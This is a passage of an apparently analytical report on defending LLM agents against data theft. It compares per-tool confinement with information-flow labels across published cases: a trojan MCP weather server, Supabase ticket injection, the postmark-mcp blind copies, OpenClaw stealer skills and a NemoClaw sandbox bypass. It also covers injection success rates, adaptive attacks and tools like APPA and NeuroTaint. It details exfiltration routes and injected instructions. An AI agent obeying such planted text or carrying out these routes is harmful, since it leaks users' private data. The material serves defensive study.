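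The rule is simple and doesn't require labelling any data, but it's coarse. A session with all six household tools has all three properties, so it needs supervision even when the model reads only one letter from the school. Flow control could require supervision only once the agent had combined untrusted text with private data. Stored results can also carry an attacker's text from one session into the next, so starting a new session doesn't necessarily remove it. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to other precautions, and warns that users may approve requests without reading them.

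### What each boundary can tell apart

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by the boundary where isolation first fails. In the household attack, that is the boundary between agent and tool, where the forecast's text starts to work as an instruction. But a defence can stop the attack elsewhere. Kairos would try to stop it at the outer edge, just before the mail leaves.

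Boundaries in different places have different information to work with:

| Can the defence distinguish… | A sandbox around each tool | Labels checked at each tool call | One boundary around the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool's connections from another's? | Yes | Only for declared calls | No |
| A permitted connection from a hidden one? | Yes, by destination | No | Yes, by destination |
| Private text from public text? | No | Yes, if the labels are correct | Only if it recognises the text |
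| A mail's recipient from its body? | No | Yes | Not reliably |

A single boundary works with an agent whose code the user can't change, and it covers scripts that no list of tools mentions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Codex-style agents, which run each task in its own cloud sandbox with network restrictions. But everything inside the boundary shares the same exits, and a prompt-injected agent can misuse any exit the task needs.

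Suppose the household uses one boundary and the forecast tool is malicious. The tool can read a copy of the balance that another tool has left inside, encode it and add it to the next forecast request. The monitor permits requests to the forecast service and doesn't recognise the encoded balance, so it lets the request through. A separate sandbox for the forecast tool would prevent it from reading the copy. The tool could then get the balance only if the model put it in a call, where the host program could check the label.

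## Which recorded attacks confinement would have stopped

Between July 2025 and June 2026, researchers and security companies published six cases that test the two remedies outside the household example. In each case, it matters where the private data came from, how it left, and whether it left through a tool's declared function or through a hidden connection made by the tool.

Here, confinement means limiting a tool, and any program it starts, to the files and hosts its declared function needs. A flow rule is the label check before each call. No published account reports tests of both remedies, so the verdicts below are inferred from the path the data took in each attack and are not the researchers' findings.

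### The weather server and the bank balance

Croce and South (2025), in *Trivial Trojans*, carried out something close to the household attack, except that their attacker wrote the weather tool. They added fewer than 25 lines of code to Anthropic's example weather server. The new code included a second tool, `send_research_data`, which posted whatever it received to webhook.site, a free website that displays incoming data to whoever created the address. It also included a prompt template, a ready-made request that the server offers to users. The template offered personalised weather advice and told the agent to look up the user's bank balance, supposedly to decide whether to recommend a taxi or a bus. It then told the agent to send the data on, supposedly to improve the service.

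The researchers loaded this server into Claude Desktop beside a server for Monzo, a British bank, connected to an author's real account. The two servers could not talk to each other. The attack went as follows:

1. The user chose the weather server's template, and the agent fetched a forecast.
2. The model found the balance tool among the tools on offer and called it.
3. The Monzo server returned the balance to the host program, which added it to the prompt.
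4. The model called `send_research_data` with the balance, the user's location and the time.
5. The weather server posted all three to webhook.site, where the researchers could read the balance, £1,469.36.

Claude Desktop required approval before every call, including the last, and the author, acting as the user, approved each one. Croce and South list this among their limitations, because a careful user might ask why a weather service needs to send data to webhook.site. A real attacker would also need a victim who had connected a bank and whose login was still valid, and Monzo's login expired after 30 hours.

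The server included the sending tool in the list it gave the host program, and the user approved a call to it by name. But a weather server doesn't need that tool, so a person writing the server's permissions would probably have given it access only to the forecast source. That would have blocked the post to webhook.site. The attacker didn't run the forecast source, so he couldn't have collected the balance there either. With only these two servers connected, confinement would have stopped the attack.

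Confinement might not have stopped this attack if the agent had also had a tool for sending mail. The template could have told the model to mail the balance, and the mail tool would have sent it without breaking any rule. Confinement might also have failed if the user had accepted AgentBound's generated permissions without reading them. AgentBound generates permissions from a server's code, and this server's code contained the webhook.site address, so the list might have allowed the server to send data there.

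A flow rule would have blocked the fourth step, because the weather server's author is not among the people allowed to read the balance. It would have blocked an email to the attacker for the same reason. But it would have had to block outright rather than ask the user, since he approved everything he was asked about. Croce and South propose a similar setting that marks a server as sensitive and restricts how other servers can interact with it.

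Without a sandbox, the weather server's code might also have been able to read the Monzo server's access token and use it to get the balance directly from the bank. Croce and South don't report trying this.

### Private data inside permitted calls

In the next two cases the data left in calls that every network rule allowed, as it did in the GitHub demonstration.

Supabase hosts databases for software developers, and its MCP server lets an agent read and change them. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, summarises a demonstration by General Analysis. A developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains instructions from an attacker. Cursor connects to the database with a role that bypasses the rules on which rows each user may see. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), the attacker's instructions direct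 the agent to fetch private data and write it into a text field that the attacker can read. Supabase adds that nobody has reported a real leak of this kind from any of its customers.

The private data, the injected text and the ticket through which the data left were all in one database, so a list of permitted hosts would have made no difference. Supabase's read-only mode, which applies confinement inside the database rather than to the network, would have stopped the agent from writing to the ticket. Even in that mode, Supabase calls prompt injection the main concern, since the agent can still read private rows and could send them out through another tool.

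A flow rule would have stopped the write, because a customer who filed a ticket may not read other customers' data. To apply the rule, the host program would need to know who can read each field. The database's row rules contain much of that information, but Cursor's role bypassed them, so somebody would have to supply it separately. Supabase had already tried adding warnings to query results and having a model look for dangerous content, and found that these reduced the risk but didn't remove it. Supabase now advises developers to keep agents away from live customer data, and recommends CaMeL to anyone who runs the whole system, including the model.

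Microsoft (2026) describes a case with a hostile tool and the same kind of exit. A finance team's agent uses a database of approved suppliers, an Outlook connection and an outside server that checks suppliers' bank details. An update to the outside server changes the tool description that the model reads, but not the tool's name or summary. The new description contains an instruction for the agent to summarise the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach the summary to its request, supposedly for fraud detection. When an analyst later asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent follows the instruction. The server returns a plausible answer and sends the invoice summary to an address the attacker controls.

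The invoices left in two steps. First the model put them in a call to a server the team had approved, and then that server sent them on through a connection the team couldn't see. Confinement would have stopped neither step, because the call went to a permitted destination and the team couldn't sandbox a program on somebody else's machine.

A flow rule would have stopped the first step if the invoices' label had excluded the checking service. The team would need to label the invoices separately from suppliers' bank details, which the service needs for its ordinary work. A single label on the whole database would either block that work or let the invoices through. A host program could also require new approval whenever a description changes, which Microsoft recommends for important agents. Microsoft also recommends filters that look for sensitive data in outgoing calls, and it sells such filters.

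It is unclear how much of this happened. Microsoft says the techniques appeared in 2026 in attacks on a growing range of business agents, but it names no victim and gives no count. The finance team seems to be an illustration that either combines several attacks or isn't based on any particular one.

### Code that sends the data itself

The household's count of exits assumed that a hostile tool would use a hidden connection of its own. The first malicious MCP server found in the wild apparently didn't use one.

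Postmark delivers email for other businesses. In September 2025 somebody published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript software. Koi Security, which found the theft, says the author copied Postmark's genuine server and, in version 1.0.16, added one line that blind-copied every email to his own address. Postmark confirms the blind copies and says it had nothing to do with the package. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious software, also dates the leak from that version.

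No account specifies which connection the copies used, but it was probably Postmark's own. A blind copy is an extra recipient on an existing email, and the service that delivers the email also delivers the copy. According to the package's description, which Snyk reproduces, the package used the official Postmark software. So the tool probably made only the connections it was supposed to make, and a sandbox that limited it to contacting Postmark would have let every copy through.

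A flow rule would have failed as well, because the host program checks the recipients in the call that the model writes, and the tool added another recipient after that check. Nothing unusual appeared in the model's context, and the attack did not require deceiving it. If the host program had treated the mail tool as able to reach anyone, it would have allowed only public text in emails, which would have been safe but would have made the tool of little use to a business.

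Lampson's masking rule would have stopped this attack. Here, the rule means that the tool may add no recipients of its own. A proxy could enforce it by reading the tool's request to Postmark and refusing any recipient that wasn't in the model's call. A list of allowed hosts is weaker than the confinement Lampson described, and would not have stopped the attack.

The damage is hard to estimate. Koi Security estimates that about 300 organisations were sending between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day to the attacker, but it bases this on 1,500 weekly downloads and a guess that a fifth of them were in use. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total. Koi also emphasises the trust that the package earned over 15 clean versions. But The Hacker News dates the upload to 15 September and Snyk dates version 1.0.18 to 17 September, so if both are right, the clean period lasted two days at most.

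The malicious skills for OpenClaw are closer to the case assumed in the count of exits. OpenClaw is an assistant that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is a marketplace for its skills. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Koi examined 2,857 of these skills and found 341 malicious, or about 12%. Of the malicious skills, 335 listed other software as a prerequisite, and the supposed prerequisite installed Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs.

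Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, cites Bitdefender's finding that about 17% of the skills Bitdefender analysed were malicious. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* gives a later and higher count, from a less direct source. It attributes all 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which published 677. A few accounts can therefore produce most of such a total, and the total doesn't measure how many people installed the skills.

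The stealer reads data on the user's computer and sends it out itself, so the model does not carry it. If the agent runs the installer in a sandbox, the stealer cannot open the user's files or contact its author. But some skills told the user to paste a command into a terminal, and a program started that way runs outside the agent's sandbox with all the user's permissions. A flow rule that treated the skill's text as untrusted might have refused to run the command, but once the program was running, there were no further calls for the rule to check.

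Another group of skills sent the secret keys of cryptocurrency accounts out through the messaging service Telegram. A sandbox would have blocked this unless the agent had permission to use Telegram for its own messages.

ClawHub began scanning skills after the first reports, but Unit 42 found five harmful ones that ClawHub hadn't blocked between February and May 2026. Two installed data-stealing malware, and a third evaded scanners because it was too large for them to process. The other two made money for their authors without stealing data. One steered financial advice towards links that paid its publisher, and the other had many agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's account. Limits on where private data may go wouldn't stop schemes like these.

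#### A sandbox that kept its rules

Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox, with rules that specify which hosts each program may contact. Git, for example, may contact GitHub. Pearl (2026) tested NemoClaw for the security company Lasso and got data out in two ways, described in *Thinking Outside The Box*.

In both attacks, the user asked for a program that tracks cryptocurrency prices, and the agent installed software containing a hostile script, which the installer ran automatically. The first script read the file where OpenClaw keeps its passwords and keys, then used GitHub's own command-line program to publish the contents in a pull request on the attacker's repository. The second tried different combinations of program and host until it found one that the rules allowed, then sent the recent command history to a Discord server every few minutes. It also changed the standing instructions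 that OpenClaw follows in later sessions.

Pearl writes that the sandbox "behaved exactly as configured". Nvidia rejected the report as outside the scope of its disclosure programme and said that NemoClaw uses the sandbox to limit the impact of such attacks. Pearl disputes that the sandbox limited the impact. The demonstration required Pearl to install the GitHub program and allow the Discord connection by hand, although later versions of NemoClaw support Discord without this manual permission.

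The sandbox did limit what the scripts could read. In TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration*, Pearl said that without it the attacker could have reached the rest of the computer, including cloud passwords and browser cookies. The sandbox failed to protect what was inside it because its rules identified the program making a connection but not the program that had started it. The hostile script started GitHub's program, which had the permission the script lacked. This is another case of the confused deputy, with GitHub's program in the place of the compiler.

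Tighter confinement would have stopped both scripts by letting the installer read only the new project's folder and download only from the software registry. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, the same limits would apply to everything the installer starts. Neither script could then have opened OpenClaw's keys or the command history, or contacted GitHub or Discord even through another program.

A flow rule on tool calls is less dependable here. The only call was a command to install software, and the command contained no private data. In the first attack, the host program might have refused the command because the agent had read a stranger's instructions for installing the project. In the second, the user had named the hostile package himself, so the command could have counted as trusted.

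Pearl instead proposes a rule on data flow at the sandbox's outer edge. The rule would stop data from a password file going to an unrecognised destination, and have a second model compare doubtful requests with what the user wanted. The first check, as TechTalks describes it, might have missed the pull request because GitHub is a recognised destination. Stopping the attack would then have depended largely on the second model.

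### The verdicts compared

| Case | Status | Source of the data | Exit | Would confining each tool have stopped it? | Would a flow rule at each call have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and bank | Demonstration | Bank server | A sending tool on the weather server's own list | Yes, unless the instructions named another tool | Yes |
| Supabase tickets | Demonstration | Database | Permitted write to a ticket | Only by making the database read-only | Yes |
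| Altered description | Reported pattern, no named victim | Unpaid invoices | Permitted call, then the remote server's hidden connection | No | Yes, if invoices have their own label |
| postmark-mcp | Malicious release | Outgoing mail | Added recipient, probably through the permitted mail service | No, if the sandbox limits only hosts | No |
| OpenClaw stealers | Malicious releases | User's computer | The stealer's hidden connection | Yes, unless the user runs the installer | Perhaps, by refusing the command |
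| NemoClaw | Demonstration | Files in the sandbox | Hostile script, through permitted hosts | Yes, but Nvidia's rules did not | Perhaps in one attack of two |

A flow rule would have stopped the three attacks in which the model carried the data, while confinement would reliably have stopped at most one of them. Where code sent the data itself, the flow rule has little to check and confinement does better, although it needs finer rules than a list of allowed hosts. These results fit the argument that each remedy meets a condition that the other does not. Even if the configuration met both conditions, the blind copies would still get out, because permission to contact the mail service is broader than permission to write only to the people named in the call.

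Only postmark-mcp and the OpenClaw skills are known to be software that real attackers released, and in both cases the tool itself was malicious. This does not establish that hostile tools are the main danger in practice, or that injected text is mostly a laboratory problem.

### What would show who the attacker usually is

That conclusion would depend heavily on how people found the cases. A hostile package sits in a public registry, where a security company can scan it along with thousands of others. Injected text may exist only in one company's inbox or ticket system, and the agent carries out the theft through calls it was allowed to make. Microsoft says its own case may trigger no alert under default settings. So even if thefts by injected text were common, they might well be missing from a collection like this one.

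Published lists of attacks don't always help, because some mix demonstrations with thefts. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) classifies 38 kinds of threat and includes a threat if an attack has succeeded in a laboratory. That is reasonable for a catalogue of what can go wrong. But it also presents a theft from private GitHub repositories as a real-world incident in which attackers planted malicious files. This appears to be the demonstration that Invariant Labs ran on its own repositories, yet anyone counting thefts from the paper would include it.

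Classifying the cases as "tool or text" is also too simple. In the weather case and in Microsoft's case, the attackers wrote the tool but used text to make the model send them the data. An incident report would need to record who supplied the hostile material and, separately, whether the data left inside a call that the model wrote.

The first requires the text and version of each tool the agent used, including its description at the time. The second requires the agent's tool calls with their arguments, and a record of what each tool then sent over the network. If the stolen data is in a call, the model carried it; if it appears only in the network record, the tool obtained it some other way. Host programs can log the calls, but something outside the tool, such as a sandbox or a proxy, has to record the network traffic. For postmark-mcp, that record would also have to show the contents of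 the request, since the destination was legitimate.

Even good records of known incidents would not show what share of attacks confinement would have stopped, because they would leave out attacks nobody detected. Researchers could get a fairer sample by starting from stolen data. For example, they could place unique fake passwords in the private files and mailboxes of many volunteers' agents, wait for somebody to try one, and trace how it got out. This would miss attackers who never use what they steal, but it would detect hostile tools and hostile text more evenly. Nobody appears to have published such a study of agents.

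## How easily the model can still be made to carry data out

The relay argument holds only if text from an outsider can steer the model. Developers now train their models to ignore such text, so attempts to move data out through the model may fail much more often than they used to. How often they still work depends on which model the agent uses and how hard the attacker tries.

### A small model that nearly always complied

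In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured the relay in a simple setting. They built an agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and placed a secret in its prompt. The user asked only for a summary of a web page, which the agent fetched automatically. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to the researchers' own server, supposedly to check the connection.

The researchers put the instruction in the page's title, description, body or link text, and used it to request the secret either whole or in four pieces. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

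The agent contacted the researchers' server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%. The agent did so in 238 of the 240 runs where the instruction asked for the whole secret. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's answer to the user gave no sign of the theft. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

Asking for the secret in pieces worked less often, in 185 of 240 runs. It's unclear how much of the secret got out in those runs. The paper reports that sensitive data appeared in the first request 26.3% of the time but in the first three requests only 15.8%, which is impossible under the paper's own definition.

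Lan and colleagues then tested several defences against the easiest version of the attack, with 30 runs each. Telling the model never to follow instructions from web pages reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 66.7%. Marking the page as untrusted data had no effect by itself. A list of permitted domains stopped every attack, although the model still tried to send the secret every time. This result supports limiting where tools can connect, but the attacker's domain was easy to block because it was plainly not on the list.

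Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the test favoured the attacker because the secret was already in the prompt and the agent had few other instructions. They suspect that larger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Results for the newest closed models suggest the opposite, probably because developers have trained those models specifically to resist injection.

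### Results for the newest models

Developers publish their own tests of a model in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers two tests of indirect injection. One uses GPT-Red, which OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes as a model trained to find weaknesses in other models. The other uses attacks from Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions to break AI systems.

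Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Claude Opus 5's results on Gray Swan's benchmark, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the model's result on Anthropic's browser test. Gray Swan publishes its own results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports the tracker's injection rates.

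| Model | Test | Did the attacker adapt to the model? | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's test of agents that read outside content | Automated attacker, also used in training | 0.21% of attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan: coding, computer use and tool use | No, the attacks date from April 2026 or earlier | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | Apparently not | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
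| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios | Probably, as in its test of Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | Apparently not | 2.3% within 15 attempts |

The rows can't be used to rank the models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, 20.0% of the time in the Gray Swan results for Opus 5 and 27.0% of the time in those for Astra. The two tests must therefore have differed in their attacks or settings. Successes in the Gray Swan test of Astra also include deleting data and making unauthorised payments, so the 8.5% figure does not measure data theft alone.

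Comparisons within one test are more informative. On OpenAI's own test, the attack success rate fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra. Part of the improvement may be specific to GPT-Red, since OpenAI trains its models against it. But Astra also did better in a test where an agent found a simulated message board with instructions to disclose private information and do other improper things. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

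Some of the protection comes from software around the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that Anthropic's safeguards reduced the share of attempts that hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. A developer who uses a model without such safeguards can't assume the lower rate.

The choice of model matters a lot. In Gray Swan's tracker, 15 attacks were enough to compromise Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A family that runs its assistant on such a model for privacy could make it much easier for a stranger to get the assistant to carry data out.

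### Attacks written for the defence

Testing a defence only against a fixed set of attacks can make it look much better than it is. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Some were designed to stop injection, and others to stop users from getting forbidden answers from a model.

The researchers used adaptive attacks, meaning attacks revised to beat a particular defence. In the automated versions, software proposed a text, tried it against the defence, scored the result and used the score to improve the text. More than 500 people also competed to break the defences. Most of the 12 defences failed more than 90% of the time.

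Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than standard ones. Spotlighting, a defense that marks parts of the prompt so that the model can tell which text to trust, had an attack success rate as low as 1% with a standard set of attacks and above 95% with adaptive ones. MetaSecAlign trains the model to resist injection, but the attack success rate against it rose from 2% to 96%. In a smaller comparison, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human attackers together succeeded in all of them. Some successful texts presented the attacker's request as a company rule or as a step the user's task required.

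Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, the detector's confidence score. A stranger who plants text in a forecast gets much less feedback, but if the family uses a commercial assistant, he can buy the same product and practise on it. The study did not test flow control or confinement, and it predates Opus 5 and Astra, so it can't show how often their defences would fail.

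*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an outside firm's test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with automatic safety checks in place of user approval. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed his own attack, which worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample. His attack made the agent run his code, so what he could have stolen would depend partly on the sandbox.

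Attackers also keep inventing new methods. In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter warns that they now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests models on long business tasks in which the attackers' goals include data theft. PromptArmor says *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan reports an attack success rate of 2.5% for that model.

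### When the attacker can try again

Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who tries many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. If the rate is 0.2%, 100 attempts give about an 18% chance, and the attacker needs about 350 attempts for a 50% chance.

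But attempts often aren't independent. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios, and the attack always works in one of them and never in the others. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who tries 100 times in a randomly chosen scenario still has only a 1% chance of succeeding. For the same reason, resending a text that has already failed may achieve little.

Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100, compared with the 38% and 99% expected if attempts were independent. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports a large difference between settings. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of first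 attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

An attacker who learns from his failures can be more likely to succeed than the formula predicts, because *p* rises as he improves the text. His failed attempts may also leave evidence. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre advises operators to log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine his method before it works.

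The calculation is different for an attacker who doesn't care whose data he gets. If he sends the same text to 10,000 agents and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, he will succeed 100 times on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. A low success rate therefore protects an individual family much better than it protects all the users of a popular assistant as a group.

### Leaks without an attacker

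A model can also send data to the wrong place by mistake. OpenAI tested this separately from injection by giving models workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Each task could be completed safely. Astra disclosed data improperly 4.3% of the time, compared with 14.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding a policy on when to ask for confirmation reduced Sol's rate to 8.8% but did not measurably reduce Astra's, which was 4.5%.

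OpenAI made these tasks difficult on purpose, so the rates don't show how often ordinary users lose data. But they do mean that resisting injection isn't enough to prevent leaks. For example, if the household assistant confuses two people called Anna and emails the balance to the wrong one, confinement won't stop the email, but a label check could.

### How much a low rate is worth

Some people think the remaining risk from injection is small enough to accept. In ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, Anthropic's Boris Cherny says training combined with other layers of defence brings the success rate of injections to "~0". An agent that meets all three of Willison's conditions leaks data only if the model follows the attacker's instructions. If that happens twice in a thousand attempts, a family that rarely receives hostile text may lose more from a system that refuses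 useful tasks than from data theft.

David C objects that a language model doesn't separate instructions from data, and his objection doesn't depend on how often attacks currently succeed. He therefore wants designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to limit the agent with "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards". He favours a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. He says that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be suitable for a language model.

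He published this in December 2025, before Opus 5 and Astra. Those models' results show that a model can resist nearly all the attacks in a test even without such a separation. His argument explains why a low attack success rate is not a guarantee, though it doesn't imply that attacks usually succeed. The adaptive attacks give a practical reason to take the remaining risk seriously. A family with little to steal could reasonably rely on a well-defended model, but a company whose agent reads thousands of messages from strangers and has access to customer records could not, because an attacker there can keep trying.

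A larger test could change this assessment. It would give skilled attackers weeks to work against a late-2026 model, full knowledge of its defences and hundreds of attempts per scenario, and it would count only stolen data as success. If the attackers stole almost nothing, the relay argument would be much weaker for that model. Attackers would then have more reason to write hostile tools that send the data out directly, so confinement would matter more. If they succeeded in most scenarios, the low rates in system cards would be a poor guide to what a determined thief could do, and even a family using the best model would need limits outside the model to protect anything valuable.

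## What flow control blocks needlessly and what it misses

Suppose a parent asks the household assistant to check the bank balance, read the swimming club's web page and then email the club to say that a child will come on Saturday. A host program that gives the whole conversation one label will block the email, even though it contains nothing from the bank or the web page.

Neither read alone would have blocked the email. In Kolluri and colleagues' version of the rules, an email can be sent if it satisfies either the trusted-action rule or the permitted-flow rule. If the agent has read only the balance, the conversation is private but trusted, so the email passes the first rule. If it has read only the web page, the conversation is untrusted but public, so the email passes the second. Once the agent has read both, the email fails both rules, as does every later email to anyone except the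 parents and the bank. The agent also can no longer use the page fetcher or the forecast tool.

*APPA* proves that if a call fails because of the conversation's label, no further reads will make it pass, because combining labels only removes readers or trust. A new session would restore the tools, but the agent would lose what it had found out.

Gregory and colleagues call this label creep. In their simulation, they compared several arrangements of agents with an ideal one, in which agents pass data directly to whichever agent needs it. The gap widened as tasks grew from four to 20 tool calls. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents helped, but they conclude that systems also need declassification, the deliberate loosening of the secrecy label on a piece of data.

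Researchers have tested FIDES, CaMeL and SPA on AgentDojo, but it hardly measures this problem. *APPA* points out that in most of its tasks the agent reads something and then acts towards a single goal, so there is no later step for an accumulated label to block.

### APPA: reading in a separate branch

APPA lets the agent read the club's page without spoiling the main conversation:

1. The agent opens a branch, which is a copy of the conversation with the same label, and fixes the form that the answer must take.
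2. The branch fetches the page, and only the branch's label becomes untrusted.
3. The host program checks that the branch's answer has exactly the agreed form.
4. It passes the answer to the main conversation and discards the branch's text.

For the club, the answer might be one of seven weekdays and a yes or no on whether places are free. APPA also allows numbers within set limits and short lists of such values, but no free text, so an injected instruction can't get back into the main conversation. The branch starts with a copy of the main conversation's text, so it must also start with that conversation's label. Otherwise the agent could open a branch to remove the label on the balance.

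An answer in a fixed form can still be false, because an attacker who has altered the page can make the branch return "Sunday". The answer therefore stays untrusted, and would make the main conversation untrusted too, unless the operator has decided that such answers may count as trusted. Likewise, a yes or no about the balance stays secret unless the operator has decided otherwise, because it reveals something about the balance.

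The theorem about branches is that nothing a branch reads changes the main conversation's label while the branch is running. If the agent abandons the branch, the label doesn't change. If the branch returns a value, the main label combines only with that value's label. Approvals don't carry over between a branch and the main conversation. The proof is short because each conversation has its own label. It assumes that every tool's declaration is accurate and that the checking software works, and it excludes covert channels. A branch can't take back an email it has already sent.

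*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) applies programming-language research to reach a similar design. As in FIDES, the main agent can use a result from untrusted text without reading it. But here the sub-agent that reads the text can also call tools, because the label checks restrict what it can do after reading.

APPA's developers tested it on AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks, and Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office tasks they wrote to exercise APPA's features. In one Bench-Corp task, the agent has to check a confidential personnel record, file a note and still be able to mail the whole company. They ran both sets on GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Luna had ignored every injection in 160 unprotected AgentDojo runs, which would have made any defence look perfect. In half of the new runs, they therefore added a prompt that encouraged the agent to follow instructions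 it came across.

The table pools the three models and both kinds of run. It gives results for both setups that the researchers built from FIDES's mechanisms.

| Test and defence | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bench-Corp, APPA with its rules left open | 91.0% | 32.8% |
| Bench-Corp, APPA | 89.2% | 0 of 600 runs |
| Bench-Corp, FIDES setups | 40.5%, 41.0% | 31.7%, 31.2% |
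| AgentThreatBench, no defence | 90.0% | 32.6% |
| AgentThreatBench, APPA | 70.8% | 0 of 720 runs |
| AgentThreatBench, FIDES setups | 66.4%, 47.4% | 14.4%, 8.6% |

The FIDES figures are weak evidence about FIDES in general. The policies in these setups didn't express some of Bench-Corp's requirements, such as exactly who may receive an email or which step has to come first, so the host program couldn't enforce them. In a separate check, both setups blocked all 30 deliveries that the user had authorised, because their policies didn't tie each record to its permitted recipients. APPA completed 24. In the other six, the agent answered through the wrong tool or reworded a required sentence.

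APPA's loss on AgentThreatBench is partly due to scoring. In three of the tasks, correct answers often failed because they lacked an exact phrase the scorer required.

With Luna on Bench-Corp, APPA completed 88.0% of tasks, but only 56.5% when the agent couldn't open branches. Without the remedies that APPA offers after a refusal, such as asking for approval of one call, it completed 35.0%. No attack succeeded in any of these versions.

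Even if the 600 runs had been independent, seeing no successful attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.5%. But the runs repeated 20 scenarios, and nobody rewrote the attacks to get past APPA. The results are good evidence that branches recover useful work, but weaker evidence that APPA would stop a determined attacker.

### Influence without copying

Another way to block less is to attach fewer labels. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs flowed into each tool call and keeps only their labels. With an agent running on the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the needless labels but missed a real flow in 3.9% of episodes. Under an integrity rule like that of FIDES, it blocked all 34 attack calls. Whoever sets up such a system must choose how many missed flows to accept in exchange for fewer refusals.

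Flows are easy to miss because text can influence an agent without appearing in what the agent writes. Suppose a fake policy notice tells the agent to forward all mail to a "compliance" address, and the agent later forwards an ordinary letter there. The letter contains no text from the notice, but the agent wouldn't have forwarded it without the notice.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that tries to trace how content influences an agent's actions. The paper distinguishes three kinds of influence. The agent may put the content into a tool call, perhaps paraphrased. The content may affect only which call the agent makes. Or the agent may store the content and use it in a later session. NeuroTaint saves a record of the stored text's origin with the text and restores that record when the agent retrieves it.

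For each sensitive call, NeuroTaint goes through the outside texts that could have reached it:

1. It adds a unique code to each text when the agent receives it, and looks for that code in the call.
2. It measures how many characters the text and the call share in the same order.
3. It compares their meanings, using numerical representations of the whole text and of short passages.
4. If none of this finds a match, it replaces the text with a neutral one and asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call anyway.

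Only the last step could catch the policy notice. It relies on a model's guess about what the agent would have done, so it provides no more than evidence of influence.

Cai and colleagues built a test set of 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, outside text influences a sensitive call. NeuroTaint raised 203 alarms and caught 187 of the 200 real flows, for a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 93.5%. Most of the 13 misses involved content that the agent had paraphrased several times or stored. When the outside text affected only which call the agent made, NeuroTaint found 37 of 40 flows.

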